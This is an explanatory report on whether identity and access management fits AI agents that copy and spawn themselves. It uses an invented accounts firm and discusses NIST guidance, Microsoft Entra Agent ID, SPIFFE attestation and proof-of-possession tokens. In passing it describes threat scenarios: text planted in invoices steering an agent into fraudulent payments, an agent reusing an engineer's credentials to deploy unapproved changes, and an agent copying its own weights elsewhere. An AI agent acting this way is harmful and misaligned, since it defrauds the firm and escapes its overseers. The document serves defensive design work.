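# Whether Identity and Access Management Works for AI Agents That Copy and Spawn Themselves

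## What access management assumes and what a model instance is

Identity and access management (IAM) is the part of computer security that controls who may do what in a system. It consists of five jobs: naming the party that acts (identification), checking that the name is genuine (authentication), limiting what that party may do (authorisation), recording what it did (auditing), and withdrawing its access once it is no longer needed (revocation). *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, groups similar work under identity management, access control and credential management. The purpose of IAM is accountability. In August 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Back to the Future*, a post on agents by staff members Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo. The post treats accountability as a core tenet of IAM, meaning that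 a system should verify both the identity and the permissions of whoever attempts a transaction.

Engineers developed identity and access management (IAM) for human users and later extended it to programs that repeat the same tasks on a schedule. An AI agent, a program in which an AI model chooses the steps towards a goal, doesn't closely resemble either. One model can run as thousands of copies at once, work for many people, and start further copies to help with a task. Specialists disagree about how much of IAM still works for such agents.

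Suppose a firm has an accounts agent that serves 40 employees. Each employee runs one main instance, which is a single running execution of the agent with its own context (the text it is working from). For each task, a main instance starts 5 subagents, which are further instances that each do part of the work. At peak, 40 main instances and 200 subagents run at once, 240 instances in all. One employee, Ana, is allowed to read the invoices of 12 suppliers and schedule payments of up to €5,000. The agent should stay within those limits when it works for Ana, and it should not use her permissions when it works for the other 39 employees.

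### The five jobs, done for a person

Suppose Ana works without the agent. She is a principal, a party the system recognises and the firm can give permissions to. Her user account is the record that represents her. The system authenticates her when she signs in with a password and a code from her phone. Firms rarely set permissions person by person, so they define roles, named bundles of permissions, and assign them to accounts.

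After sign-in, an authorization server issues an access token, which is a signed or secret string that lets whoever presents it use a service within stated limits. OAuth is the usual standard for this. Ana's software attaches the token to each request, and a policy enforcement point, a component in front of the invoice and payment systems, allows or refuses the request. It refuses requests to open a thirteenth supplier's invoices or to pay €5,001. A log records the account name, the request and the outcome. On the day Ana leaves the firm, an administrator disables the account.

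Programs need access too. A nightly job that imports bank statements has nobody to type a password, so it gets a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual faults of these accounts: developers create long-lived credentials, embed them in configuration and attach standing permissions, and nobody reviews them afterwards. A newer alternative is workload identity, a short-lived credential that a running process receives only after the system checks its properties, a step called attestation. The best-known framework for workload identity is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone.

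In everyday speech, "access" can mean several different things. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines authority as the scope of resources a principal may access and effects it may produce. A permission is a single allowed operation or access within a policy. A grant delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, and an approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation or a wider grant. Ana's authority covers 12 suppliers and payments up to €5,000. If she asks the agent to check one supplier's invoices, the grant for that task should be much smaller than her authority. Zhou and Zhang also distinguish having a tool from having the right to use it. The accounts agent can have a payment function among its tools without being authorised to pay a particular invoice.

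### What the parts take for granted

These parts rest on assumptions that people satisfy without trying.

One assumption is that a principal is a single continuous thing. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a review of about 80 standards, papers and industry reports, trace this to the body: a person stays recognisably the same through sleep, conversation and changes of social role, and fingerprints, passports and employment records all depend on that. Company directories also assume continuity when they track what *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) calls joiners, movers and leavers. Agents do not have this life cycle; a subagent may exist for only a minute. *AgentDID* (2026) similarly criticises IAM's reliance on long sessions, identities registered in advance and fixed identifiers.

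People also cannot duplicate themselves, so fraud filters treat two sign-ins from distant cities within an hour as a sign of theft. In the accounts firm, six instances (one main instance and its five subagents) routinely act for Ana at the same time. A filter that treated simultaneous activity as evidence of a stolen account would raise an alarm on every task.

Access management also makes assumptions about whom a principal acts for. A person at a browser normally acts for herself or her employer, and the system can ask her. Otsuka and colleagues find specific forms of these assumptions in the protocols. OAuth 2.0 assumes that a human consents at the time and that authority passes in one step, from one client to one service. SAML, an older standard for single sign-on, assumes a bounded session tied to a browser cookie. An agent may act hours after Ana last used her computer and pass on parts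 of the job. If it uses Ana's own login, every downstream log records its actions as hers. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* describes the agent's actions and Ana's as indistinguishable, which defeats the purpose of keeping the log.

Finally, IAM is designed for principals that are few and independent. An administrator can review 40 staff accounts in an afternoon. Requiring a second clerk to countersign large payments works because she uses her own judgment, but two instances with identical weights and instructions may well make the same mistake.

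This is less new than it first looks, since a busy website already runs as hundreds of identical processes, any of which may end within minutes. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities by the firm Entro Security, which found 144 of them for every human identity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites surveys by CyberArk that put the ratio at several dozen to one. Both companies sell identity security and their figures are far apart, but on either count non-human identities far outnumbered human ones before agents arrived. Engineers responded with workload identity, which handles duplication well.

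The harder new problem is how the copies behave. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how agent systems differ from microservices, the small cooperating programs that make up most large websites. Zhou and Zhang answer that in a conventional distributed system, programmers fix in code which component calls which and keep the controlling logic apart from untrusted data. An agent works out its sequence of calls as it goes, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read. Workload identity can establish which process is calling, which *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* considers necessary but insufficient "when the caller decides its own actions".

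The same work gives an example close to Ana's case. A network rule that lets an agent reach the payments service does not restrict which payments the agent can make, because the recipient and the amount are inside the request. Something that reads the amount therefore has to enforce Ana's €5,000 limit.

### What runs when a model runs

A trained model is a file of weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. The file does nothing until serving software loads it onto processors. The software then feeds the model text and collects the text it produces. An ordinary program sends the model its instructions and the user's request, reads the reply, carries out any tool call in it, adds the result to the context and repeats the process. Booth and colleagues draw this loop with the agent and the "reasoning model" as separate components.

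The separation matters for access because credentials normally sit with the surrounding program or a service behind it, and never in the weights. The weights also store nothing from one call to the next, so any continuity in Ana's session comes from text that the program stores and resends. Otsuka and colleagues call agents "sessionless" for roughly this reason, and argue that by default agents have nothing stable for a lasting identity to attach to.

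Otsuka and colleagues divide non-human identity into four layers. This is their most useful contribution here, because solutions go wrong when people conflate the layers. The table gives their definition of each layer and applies it to the invented firm.

| Layer | What it is | Typical evidence | How long it lasts | In the accounts firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, architecture, training history | Model card, hash of the weights | Until retraining | One model |
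| Agent configuration | Instructions, persona, tools | Agent card, hash of the instructions | A session or task | One configuration |
| Workload | A running process, container or service | SPIFFE certificate or token | Briefly | The processes that run up to 240 instances |
| Delegated authority | Authorisation from a person or organisation | OAuth token, in some cases naming the agent as actor | As long as the grant | Authority from 40 employees |

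All 240 instances share one identity at the model layer. Otsuka and colleagues point out that this is true of any two deployments of the same weights, even if they behave differently. The usual document at this layer, the model card, describes a model's training data, intended use and test results, but it provides no cryptographic guarantee that the running model matches the description.

A deployment is the weights plus a fixed configuration, and it is what the firm would call "the accounts agent". According to Otsuka and colleagues, most identity-related weaknesses arise in the configuration layer because everything in it can change. An attacker can override instructions through text the model reads, steal credentials or abuse tools without touching the weights. They say this layer lasts for a session or task. That fits the runtime state they also include in it, but a firm may leave a configuration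 unchanged for months.

The workload layer identifies which execution is communicating over the network, on which host and under which cloud account. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". It also does not correspond exactly to instances. A single server process can interleave many conversations, so one certificate might cover both Ana's instance and a colleague's, depending on how the firm arranges its machines.

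Delegated authority is an odd item on the list, as Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge, because a model, a configuration or a workload can each carry it. It belongs there because it is the only layer that shows the 240 instances are working for Ana. Their weights, instructions and processes would be identical if they all worked for somebody else. Zhou and Zhang likewise note that tasks that share a model can differ in identity and in grants.

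### Three events that go by the name of copying

Talk of agents that "copy themselves" covers three events, and they cause very different trouble.

The most common case is serving many sessions from one set of weights. When a colleague opens the accounts agent while Ana is using it, the serving software starts a second context and runs it through the weights already in memory, without copying the model. The operator controls this process and knows about every session. The danger is that a service that recognises only the deployment can't distinguish two sessions with different authority.

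When Ana's main instance needs five subagents, it asks a platform to create them, each with its own context. Because the request passes through the platform, software outside the model can record the parent, issue a credential and set limits. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes short-lived agents that systems create, clone and destroy so quickly that persistent credentials become infeasible, and it concludes that they need ephemeral ones. Registering each of the firm's 200 subagents by hand would take an administrator much longer than the subagents run.

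The event that best deserves the word "copying" is the running of the same weights on other machines. An operator does this to add capacity, and anyone may do it with a model whose weights are public. A thief could do it, and so in principle could an agent that has access to its own weight file. Outside the operator's own machines, no platform need know that the copy exists. (A firm that rents its model from a provider never holds the weights at all, so its agent has no such file to send anywhere.)

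Otsuka and colleagues discuss cloning as a single property of "a container image, a model checkpoint, or an API key", each of which can be replicated without any cryptographic difference between the copies. But these items are not equally dangerous to copy. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, and an API key is a secret string that gives access to a service. Somebody who copies the accounts agent's weights gains a capable model but no access to invoices, while copying its API key gives them that access without needing a model. The very old problem of copied keys is therefore the more serious one for access management.

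They do describe one attack that depends on easy duplication. Hundreds of instances present the same credential to a reputation or voting system and inflate the count of participants. The attacker needs only computing power, while a human conspiracy would need recruits. This works against systems that count each identity as a person. The accounts firm doesn't count identities when it decides whether Ana may see an invoice, but it would start to if it accepted a second instance's agreement as a second opinion.

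### Foundation or first principles

NIST favors starting with existing standards. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Fisher and Galluzzo call current standards and practices "the foundation upon which we will build". They drew on public comments on the February concept paper, which received over 600 formal responses according to Galluzzo (2026). Their case is largely a list of familiar mistakes: people share their passwords with agents, developers leave long-lived keys in configuration files and logs, firms grant access far too broadly, and users who face constant approval requests learn to click "allow" without reading.

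NIST argues that remedies already exist for most of this, such as tokens that expire soon, grant few permissions and work at only one service. It says each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and entitlements, bound to the user or system that operates it. NIST also concedes in the post that the standards "will need to evolve". It adds that consumer services face a harder problem because they have little control over the agents that reach them and may not be able to tell an agent from its user. A second post in the series, Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed in October.

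Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity infrastructure for agents "must be designed from first principles", not adapted by relaxing or extending the infrastructure used for people. They base this on four differences between agents and people. An agent has no biological substrate, and everything that makes it up can be changed. It does not persist as a person does, because its working context keeps resetting. Identical inputs to a model can produce different outputs, so an agent has no stable point of comparison like a fingerprint, and a check at enrolment is weak evidence of its later conduct. Finally, any legal standing it has must come from a person or an organisation.

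The two positions overlap a good deal in detail, though their slogans are opposites. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and its companion work on workload identity "Available", meaning ready for production, but only as an identity layer without authorisation. They rate OAuth 2.0 "Partial" and fail SAML. They report that Block, a payments company, already runs workload identity and OAuth together in production. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls traditional IAM "fundamentally inadequate" for agents, but it also lists a SPIFFE identifier among the acceptable anchors for an agent's identity. Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as IAM. Human login clearly does not fit agents, but NIST's foundation includes workload identity, which never required a human user.

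Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey by Gravitee as evidence that current infrastructure fails, but it arguably supports NIST. In the survey, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent principals, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Security staff have warned against shared keys for decades, and few of the organisations using them have tried the better standards and found them inadequate. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, takes a middle view in its reply to NIST. It says the gap is between the fine-grained results people expect from the identity layer and what anyone has so far put in place.

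The remaining difference between the NIST concept paper and Otsuka and colleagues is partly one of scope. The NIST paper covers agents inside an enterprise and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. Several of the worst gaps that Otsuka and colleagues identify appear when a task passes through several organisations whose logs and permissions have no common format. The accounts agent belongs to one firm, which is the setting the NIST paper covers, so a concept that works there could still fail when outside organisations are involved.

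A perfectly authenticated agent can act outside its mandate a moment later, and so can a perfectly authenticated clerk. Otsuka and colleagues regard this as a structural defect, but nobody expects authentication alone to prevent misuse. IAM has always limited the damage and left a trail to somebody who could answer for it. Their argument about accountability is stronger, because a clerk who misuses access can lose a job or face a court and an instance cannot. The trail is therefore worth little unless it continues from the instance to Ana or to the firm.

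It is more informative to test the established concepts one at a time against the 240 instances, because "foundation" and "first principles" are too broad to decide anything about a particular mechanism. A concept carries over if the firm can use it unchanged. It carries over with changes if its purpose and basic design survive but the mechanism needs an adjustment, such as a much shorter lifetime or room for a second name in a token. It fails if it depends on a property of people or fixed programs that instances lack and no adjustment can replace. SAML's browser session fails by that standard, according to Otsuka and colleagues' assessment. The rule that an enforcement point must check every protected request carries over, because a €6,000 payment exceeds Ana's limit whether Ana or her fifth subagent submits it.

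## Choosing what receives an identity: the model, the deployment, the instance or the task

Before the payment system can give the accounts agent any access, the firm has to add an entry to its directory, the database of accounts and permissions used for every access decision. Directories already hold user accounts, service accounts and roles, and an administrator can set up any of these in minutes, so they are the natural things to try.

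### Borrowing Ana's account

The quickest way to get the agent working is to let it sign in as Ana. It can then reach her 12 suppliers' invoices and is held to the €5,000 limit, as it should be. But it can also reach everything else behind her login, such as her mail and payslips, even when the task doesn't require it. An administrator who wants to stop the agent has to lock Ana out too. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group with contributors from Google, Amazon, IBM and others, describes a similar failure scenario in its design paper *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). An agent reuses an engineer's credentials to alter production settings and deploy unapproved changes, and it is unclear from the logs who acted.

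The firm could instead create a user account for the agent, as it would for a new hire. That solves the logging problem, but Microsoft advises against it in its planning guide for agents in Entra ID, its cloud directory. The agent fails sign-in rules that require an approved device, a second factor or acceptance of terms of use, because those rules are designed for people. Access reviews meant for staff who join, change roles and leave may remove the agent's access by mistake. The agent also appears among employees in the company address list. Microsoft says its detection of risky accounts works less well for agents with ordinary user accounts.

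An administrator could solve each of these problems by making an exception to a rule, but the rules protect user accounts, and an account exempt from most of them is attractive to steal. A user account therefore doesn't work as the agent's main identity. The agent may still need one, because some systems, such as Exchange mailboxes, accept only user accounts. For those systems, Microsoft lets a firm attach a user account to the agent's main identity.

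### One service account for 40 employees

A service account gives the agent its own name, but that one name covers 240 instances and 40 employees. To serve them all, the account needs their combined permissions, including access to every supplier that any employee may see and the highest payment limit that any employee has. When Ana's instance asks for a thirteenth supplier's invoices, the invoice system can identify only the accounts agent, which may well have permission to read them for somebody else. Ana's limits then depend on the agent's own software or, worse, on an instruction in the model's context. The Coalition for Secure AI describes how planted text could induce an invoice agent with broad access to change supplier records and start fraudulent payments, all under a shared technical account.

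Many organisations seem to be in this position. Shared API keys were the most common arrangement in the Gravitee survey. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the organisations that neither shared keys nor treated agents as principals used credentials inherited from people. That group would be about a third of the sample if the answers don't overlap. Gravitee sells software for managing APIs and agents and benefits from alarming figures, but the mistakes NIST listed after its public consultation are consistent with the survey.

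Microsoft also recommends against using service principals, Entra's version of service accounts, mainly because they don't require a sponsor and their lifetime isn't tied to the agent's. Those are administrative problems, and a careful firm could write its own rules to address them. It is harder to fix the lack of information about the user, because the payment system can't apply Ana's limit to a request that doesn't identify her.

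An ordinary service account with narrow permissions is enough when the agent works for no particular user, such as when the firm runs it every night to look for duplicate invoices. The agent can still use a service account under its own name when it works on an employee's behalf, but each request must also name the employee.

### A role for work nobody can predict

A role defines what its holder may do but doesn't identify the holder, so it can't serve as an identity. The firm would still want to give the agent a role. "Accounts clerk" works for Ana because whoever wrote the role knew her duties, which will be much the same next month. The agent chooses its steps as it works, and may need permission to read a single invoice for one task and to make a payment for the next. A role written in advance has to include every permission the agent might need, and most tasks will use only a fraction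 of them.

Booth and colleagues ask the public how to establish least privilege, the rule that a party should hold only the permissions its work requires, for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

The Coalition for Secure AI keeps the role but makes it one condition among several. Its sample rule for an invoice agent allows a payment if the caller has the invoice-agent role, the user has the accounts-payable analyst role, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70. This fits Ana's case almost exactly. With that change, roles can still be used for agents. The change would also be useful without agents, because Ana's 12 suppliers would not fit well in a role she shared with other clerks.

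None of the five conditions refers to an instance, so a firm can enforce the limit on a payment without giving every instance an identity. Issuing 240 identities needs another justification.

### Four possible holders

Even before agents, engineers were vague about what a program's name refers to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises OAuth. Participants discussed the client identifier, the name a program uses with an authorization server. Flanagan writes that the field has not always separated the identity of a piece of software from the identity of one running instance. This vagueness did little harm while every copy of a program did the same thing.

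For an agent there are at least four candidates: the weights, the deployment, the instance and the task. Suppose each of the 40 employees gives the accounts agent 10 tasks a day, and each task gets a fresh main instance and 5 subagents. That makes 400 tasks and 2,400 instances a day. In a year of 250 working days the firm would create 600,000 instance identities, against one for the deployment. (If each employee's main instance lasted all day, the daily figure would fall to 2,040.)

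| Holder | New identities per day | What an administrator can permit | What the log shows | What the administrator can switch off | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | None after the first | Use of an approved model | Which model acted | Every deployment of that model | Unrelated agents share one set of permissions |
| Deployment | None after the first | The most that any accounts agent may do | "The accounts agent" | The agent, for all 40 employees | One theft or fault affects everybody |
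| Instance | 2,400 | What one execution needs | Which execution acted | A single main instance or subagent | Issuing and expiring identities all day |
| Task | 400 | What one job needs | Which job the action belonged to | One job, with its 6 instances | Deciding where a task begins and ends |

An identity for the model's weights would be the most stable but the least useful for granting access. The same weights may run the accounts agent, a customer chatbot and another company's legal assistant, so permission to pay invoices would extend to all of them. The Coalition for Secure AI lists a per-model identity, such as for a fraud-detection model that several customers share. That can work for a model with one job. For other models, the weights are more useful as information about the agent requesting access. The coalition warns that an attacker could replace the approved model while the agent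 kept its credentials, and suggests that firms require a signed manifest of model, version and provider. The payment system can then refuse an agent whose model has changed, without giving the model itself any permissions.

The deployment is what people mean by "the accounts agent". A manager can own it, and an auditor can review its instructions and tools. It is also a good place to cap every instance's permissions, for example by blocking access to the payroll, whoever asks. But if one instance goes wrong and the administrator can only switch off the deployment, 40 people lose their assistant.

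Published advice conflicts on whether each instance should have its own identity. Microsoft's guidance on design patterns advises against a separate identity for each replica, on the grounds that running more copies is a matter of capacity and that extra identities fill up the directory without helping audit, access control or accountability. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends an identity for each runtime instance, so that permissions and audit records attach to that instance.

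Microsoft is right about ordinary replicas, such as ten identical web servers, because it hardly matters which one answered a request. The accounts agent's instances start out identical but then diverge, because one holds Ana's authority and her suppliers' invoices while another holds a colleague's. If an invoice contains planted instructions, only the instances that read it are suspect.

To tell interactions apart, Microsoft suggests a shared identity with session identifiers inside the application. These identifiers are enough for an investigator who trusts the application's records, but not for a payment system that must refuse one subagent and serve the other five instances working for Ana. All six share one identity, and the session identifier is only a label that the agent's own software attaches.

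Giving 2,400 instances a day their own identities can take a lot of work or very little, depending on what an identity consists of. Somebody has to create, own, review and eventually delete a directory entry, whereas a short-lived workload credential expires on its own. Otsuka and colleagues note that workload identity can distinguish thousands of simultaneous instances without enrolling each one. The accounts firm starts an average of five instances a minute over an eight-hour day, which software can easily handle.

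A task identity would cover Ana's main instance and its five subagents for as long as the job lasts. The coalition's "crew" pattern is similar, in that collaborating agents share a service-account identity with a group label. But it is hard to tell where a task ends. If Ana asks the agent to check an invoice, reads the answer and then tells it to pay, that could be one task or two. If it is one, the same identity starts with permission to read and ends with permission to pay. Only the permission has changed, and the coalition's paper deliberately keeps identity and permission separate. A task therefore seems better suited to limiting a grant of permission than to identifying the caller.

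Short-lived identities do make it harder for outside services to track a person through their agent. Flanagan worries about identifiers that let different services piece together one person's activities. If Ana's agent showed the same personal identifier on all 12 suppliers' websites, the suppliers could combine their records of what it looked up and when. They would find this harder if the identifier changed with each task. Flanagan also points out that a service can confirm an agent's authority for an action without learning who granted it. A supplier may only need to know that a request came from the firm, though the firm itself may need to know that Ana was behind it.

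### A shipped design: Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Entra Agent ID is a generally available extension of Microsoft's directory for agents. It has two main objects, the blueprint and the agent identity.

A blueprint describes a kind of agent. It records the publisher and the available roles, and it holds the credentials. According to Microsoft, the only operation it can perform in a customer's directory is creating or removing agent identities. Each agent identity stands for one agent of that kind. It has an identifier, a display name and a sponsor (the person or group accountable for it), but no credentials of its own.

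Microsoft gives the example of a "Sales Assistant Agent". A company adds one blueprint for it, then creates one agent identity for the North American sales team, one for South America, and others for enterprise customers, small businesses and startups. They all appear in the administration screens as the same kind of agent, so an administrator can apply one policy to the whole group.

If the accounts firm used this design, an instance that needed an invoice would use the blueprint's credential to request a token from Entra on behalf of the agent identity. The credential could be a certificate, a stored secret or a federated credential, which another trusted system vouches for. If the agent were working unattended, the token would name the agent identity as its subject. If Ana had signed in, the token would name Ana as the subject and the agent identity as the actor. The invoice system would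 then receive both names, whereas a plain service account would supply only one.

An administrator can approve baseline permissions on the blueprint, which all its agent identities inherit, and add permissions to a single identity. The administrator can also disable one identity to stop one agent, or disable the blueprint to stop them all. But a thief who obtains the blueprint's credential can affect every identity under it. Microsoft therefore advises one blueprint per trust boundary, meaning a group of agents that share a runtime, secrets, files and network. A break-in at one of these agents would probably expose the others anyway.

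The new identity type differs less from service principals than the advice against using them suggests. Microsoft's documentation defines an agent identity as "a special service principal". The additions are mostly administrative: a sponsor, a blueprint that manages credentials and lifetimes, and a block on certain powerful permissions. The planning guide says agents will have distinct log entries, but Microsoft's FAQ says audit logs show operations by agent identities as operations by service principals. An administrator has to look up the identifier to find out which ones were agents. On this evidence, the product fits NIST's preference for extending existing standards better than it fits a call to start from first principles.

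The number of agent identities the accounts firm should create depends on what its subagents do. Microsoft's default is one per logical agent, however many copies are running. If the subagents are interchangeable, one identity covers all 240 instances, and Ana's name in the token separates her work from her colleagues'. If some subagents only read invoices and others schedule payments, the firm would create an identity for each duty, so the subagents that read invoices would have no payment permission to misuse. Microsoft also describes a pattern with one identity per user or department, for tens to low hundreds of identities. That would give the firm 40 identities and let an administrator disable Ana's agent alone.

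Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how well its identity model suits short-lived agents. The product introduction says that an agent might be "created and destroyed thousands of times per day" and that the model suits this. The guidance on design patterns includes temporary identities, which an orchestrating agent creates for one job and then deletes, but it warns of unpredictable delays. It also says that one identity per meeting or document, at high volume, "isn't practical with directory-level identities today".

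The word "instance" causes some of the confusion. In its best practices, Microsoft recommends a unique identity "per agent instance", which seems to contradict its advice on replicas. But the next sentence warns against sharing identities between different agents, so "instance" probably means something like the North American sales agent. The meaning of "ephemeral" varies just as much. A Microsoft blog post calls agents ephemeral because they run for a couple of weeks, while one of Ana's subagents may be gone in a minute.

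The product's limits also suit agents that last for weeks. Management platforms from companies other than Microsoft can create at most 250 agent identities per blueprint when they act without a signed-in user. Microsoft's own platforms are exempt. The accounts firm's peak of 240 would just fit within the cap if its software removed each identity as soon as the instance finished. Without removals, and with work spread evenly over eight hours, the firm would reach the cap after 50 minutes. Two more employees would raise the peak to 252, which would exceed the cap even with immediate removals.

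Speed is another problem, because requests to create linked objects in quick succession, such as an agent identity and then its user account, sometimes fail. During the preview, Microsoft warned that a retry might not succeed for several minutes, which is too long for a subagent that runs for one minute. A firm that creates plain agent identities from an established blueprint may avoid this fault. Licence fees are less of an obstacle, since an agent acting for a licensed user needs no licence of its own.

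Microsoft also documents how agents running on Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud can use its Entra identities, with step-by-step instructions for agents built on Amazon's Bedrock service. The accounts firm could therefore choose between one identity and 40 without moving the agent to a different cloud, though on a non-Microsoft platform it might have to stay within the 250 cap.

### Fixed or task-dependent

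In the February concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask whether the metadata in an agent's identity should be fixed or ephemeral (for example, task-dependent). They also ask which metadata is essential, and whether identities should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries.

One passage of the Coalition for Secure AI's paper calls for a new identity for each runtime instance, while another calls for a unique identity that persists across tasks for an agent's whole life. The paper in effect recommends both, and the invoice example shows how they could fit together. The platform first registers an agent card, a record derived from the agent's code, configuration and policy. It then issues a runtime identity derived from the card. This allows administrators to review a lasting record of the agent and a specific runtime identity to appear in the log.

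The paper also separates attributes that change slowly, such as the code, model version and tools, from those that change as the agent works, such as its current task and surroundings. Access policies can use both. This makes NIST's question less pressing, because an agent can keep the same identity when Ana gives it a new job, and only its metadata needs to change.

For the accounts firm, this suggests one directory entry for the deployment, with an owner and a limit on what any instance may do. Each instance would receive a short-lived credential that refers back to that entry, and the grant would include Ana's name and the limits of the task. The administrator then has one entry to review, while software issues 2,400 credentials a day and lets them expire. Entra Agent ID already provides most of what the deployment's entry needs and can name Ana in the token, but when her instances share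 an agent identity, only session labels distinguish them. A firm that never needs to refuse one of Ana's instances while serving another could accept that. If one subagent misbehaved, though, the firm would have to stop all of Ana's agent work to be sure of stopping that subagent.

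## Proving which instance is calling

For each instance to have its own short-lived credential, something has to give the right credential to the right instance, and the invoice system has to be able to check it. Traditionally, an administrator puts a long random string, called a shared secret, in the agent's configuration, and the invoice system accepts any caller that presents it.

The invoice system can't tell the 240 instances apart by their secret, because they all load the same one from their shared configuration. Giving each instance its own secret would help only until someone copied a running instance, because the copy would include the secrets in its memory. NIST says more generally that static API keys and bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, don't prove identity.

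Engineers have two main remedies, which work best together. Workload attestation inspects the process that asks for a credential instead of relying on an installed secret. Key-bound tokens are useless to a thief who lacks the matching private key.

### Workload attestation, step by step

SPIFFE defines a format for workload names and credentials, and SPIRE is software that issues them. A SPIFFE name consists of a trust domain, which covers everything one organisation or department vouches for, and a path that identifies the workload. The credential, called a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID), is a signed document containing that name. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a separate identity protocol for agents, lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies that run SPIFFE in production.

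SPIRE has a central server and a helper program on every machine. (Its documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it is unrelated to AI.) An administrator first registers the workload by pairing a name with selectors, which are properties that SPIRE can verify. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) gives the example of a payment service that must run on an Amazon cloud machine in a given security group. The service must also start from a given image, which is a template for a container, the isolated package in which a program runs. Finally, it must run in a given namespace and under a given service account in Kubernetes, a system that schedules containers. The accounts firm could register its agent in much the same way.

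SPIRE then checks the machine. On Amazon's cloud, the helper gets the machine's identity document from Amazon, and the server checks with Amazon that the document is valid. On the firm's own hardware, the proof can come from a key in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip. Once the machine passes, the server gives the helper its own SVID and the registration entries that this machine may serve. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, the helper then obtains signed SVIDs for those entries and stores them before any workload requests one.

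When the accounts agent's program starts, it requests an identity from the helper over a local channel. The request requires neither a password nor the agent's name. The helper gets the caller's process ID from the operating system and uses it to look up properties such as the user ID, container image and service account. If these match the selectors, the helper returns the SVID and its private key. An unrelated program on the same machine could make the same request, but its properties would not match the accounts agent's entry.

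SVIDs in certificate form last one hour by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*, and the helper normally renews them halfway through. It sends the new certificate to the program over an open connection, without a restart. Vega acknowledges that somebody who steals a workload's key can impersonate the workload until the key expires. With the default settings, a thief would have between 30 and 60 minutes. That is long compared with a subagent that runs for one minute, but the firm can set a shorter lifetime for each registration entry.

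*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that attestation works only where the firm controls the machines. The accounts firm can't use its own SPIRE server to inspect an agent that runs at a supplier. Within the firm, though, this dependence on controlled machines is useful because someone who copies the agent's program and weights to a laptop can't get a new SVID there. The laptop fails the machine check.

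### Tokens that need a private key

A key pair consists of a private key, which makes signatures, and a public key, which anyone can use to check them. A service that demands a fresh signature can tell whether the caller has the private key without seeing it. The JWT-SVID doesn't offer this protection because it is a bearer token, so a service that receives one can pass it on and appear to be the original caller. Its default lifetime is five minutes for that reason, and SPIFFE recommends the certificate form of SVID whenever possible.

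Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web connections, ordinarily requires only the server to prove its identity. In mutual TLS, the client does too, by sending a certificate and signing data from the opening exchange with its private key. *RFC 8705*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, extends this to OAuth access tokens. The authorization server puts a hash of the client's certificate, a short fingerprint computed from it, into the token. When the accounts agent presents the token, the invoice system compares that hash with the hash of the certificate used on the connection.

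Suppose one of Ana's tokens ends up in a log file and a thief copies it. If the thief connects with a different certificate, the hash won't match. The thief can also copy Ana's certificate, which isn't secret, but can't produce the signature that goes with it. One inconvenience is that the agent's program needs a new access token whenever SPIRE renews the certificate, because the hash covers the whole certificate.

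Mutual TLS covers a connection, not each request sent over it, so if a proxy ends the encrypted connection and opens another to the invoice system, the invoice system receives the proxy's certificate. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an Internet Engineering Task Force standard (*RFC 9449*), avoids this by having the client send a signed proof with every request. The proof contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token. The token contains a fingerprint of the client's public key. WorkOS, a vendor of login software, explains that a stolen token fails without a new signature, and a stolen proof fails at another address or after its short time window. To prevent a proof from being reused within that window, the service has to record which identifiers it has already accepted.

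The DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request, where a payment's amount would normally be. A compromised proxy that could read the traffic might change €500 to €4,900 and forward the request with the original proof. SPIFFE's guidance on its newest credential format, *WIT-SVID*, favours proofs tied to a specific action and its parameters. For Ana's payments, those parameters would include the supplier and the amount.

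A private key can prove which instance is calling only if it stays with one workload. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, found that a stolen token worked in their system once the attacker could present the victim's SVID. Copying an instance can let an attacker, or just a second subagent, present the original's SVID.

### Four ways to copy an instance

The table shows what the invoice system could determine from SPIRE credentials after different kinds of copying. The last two rows apply only if the workload's own key is in a security chip, which SPIRE doesn't set up by default.

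| Copy | Name | Private key | Can the invoice system tell the copies apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two containers from one image, same machine | Same | Possibly the same | Not reliably |
| Two containers from one image, different machines | Same | Different | Only by their keys |
| Two containers with separate registrations | Different | Different | Yes |
| Forked process | Same | Same | No |
| Restored snapshot with a valid key | Same | Same until renewal | No |
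| Hardware key, copy on another machine | Same | The copy has no key | Yes, since the copy can't sign |
| Hardware key, two processes on one machine | Same | Same | No |

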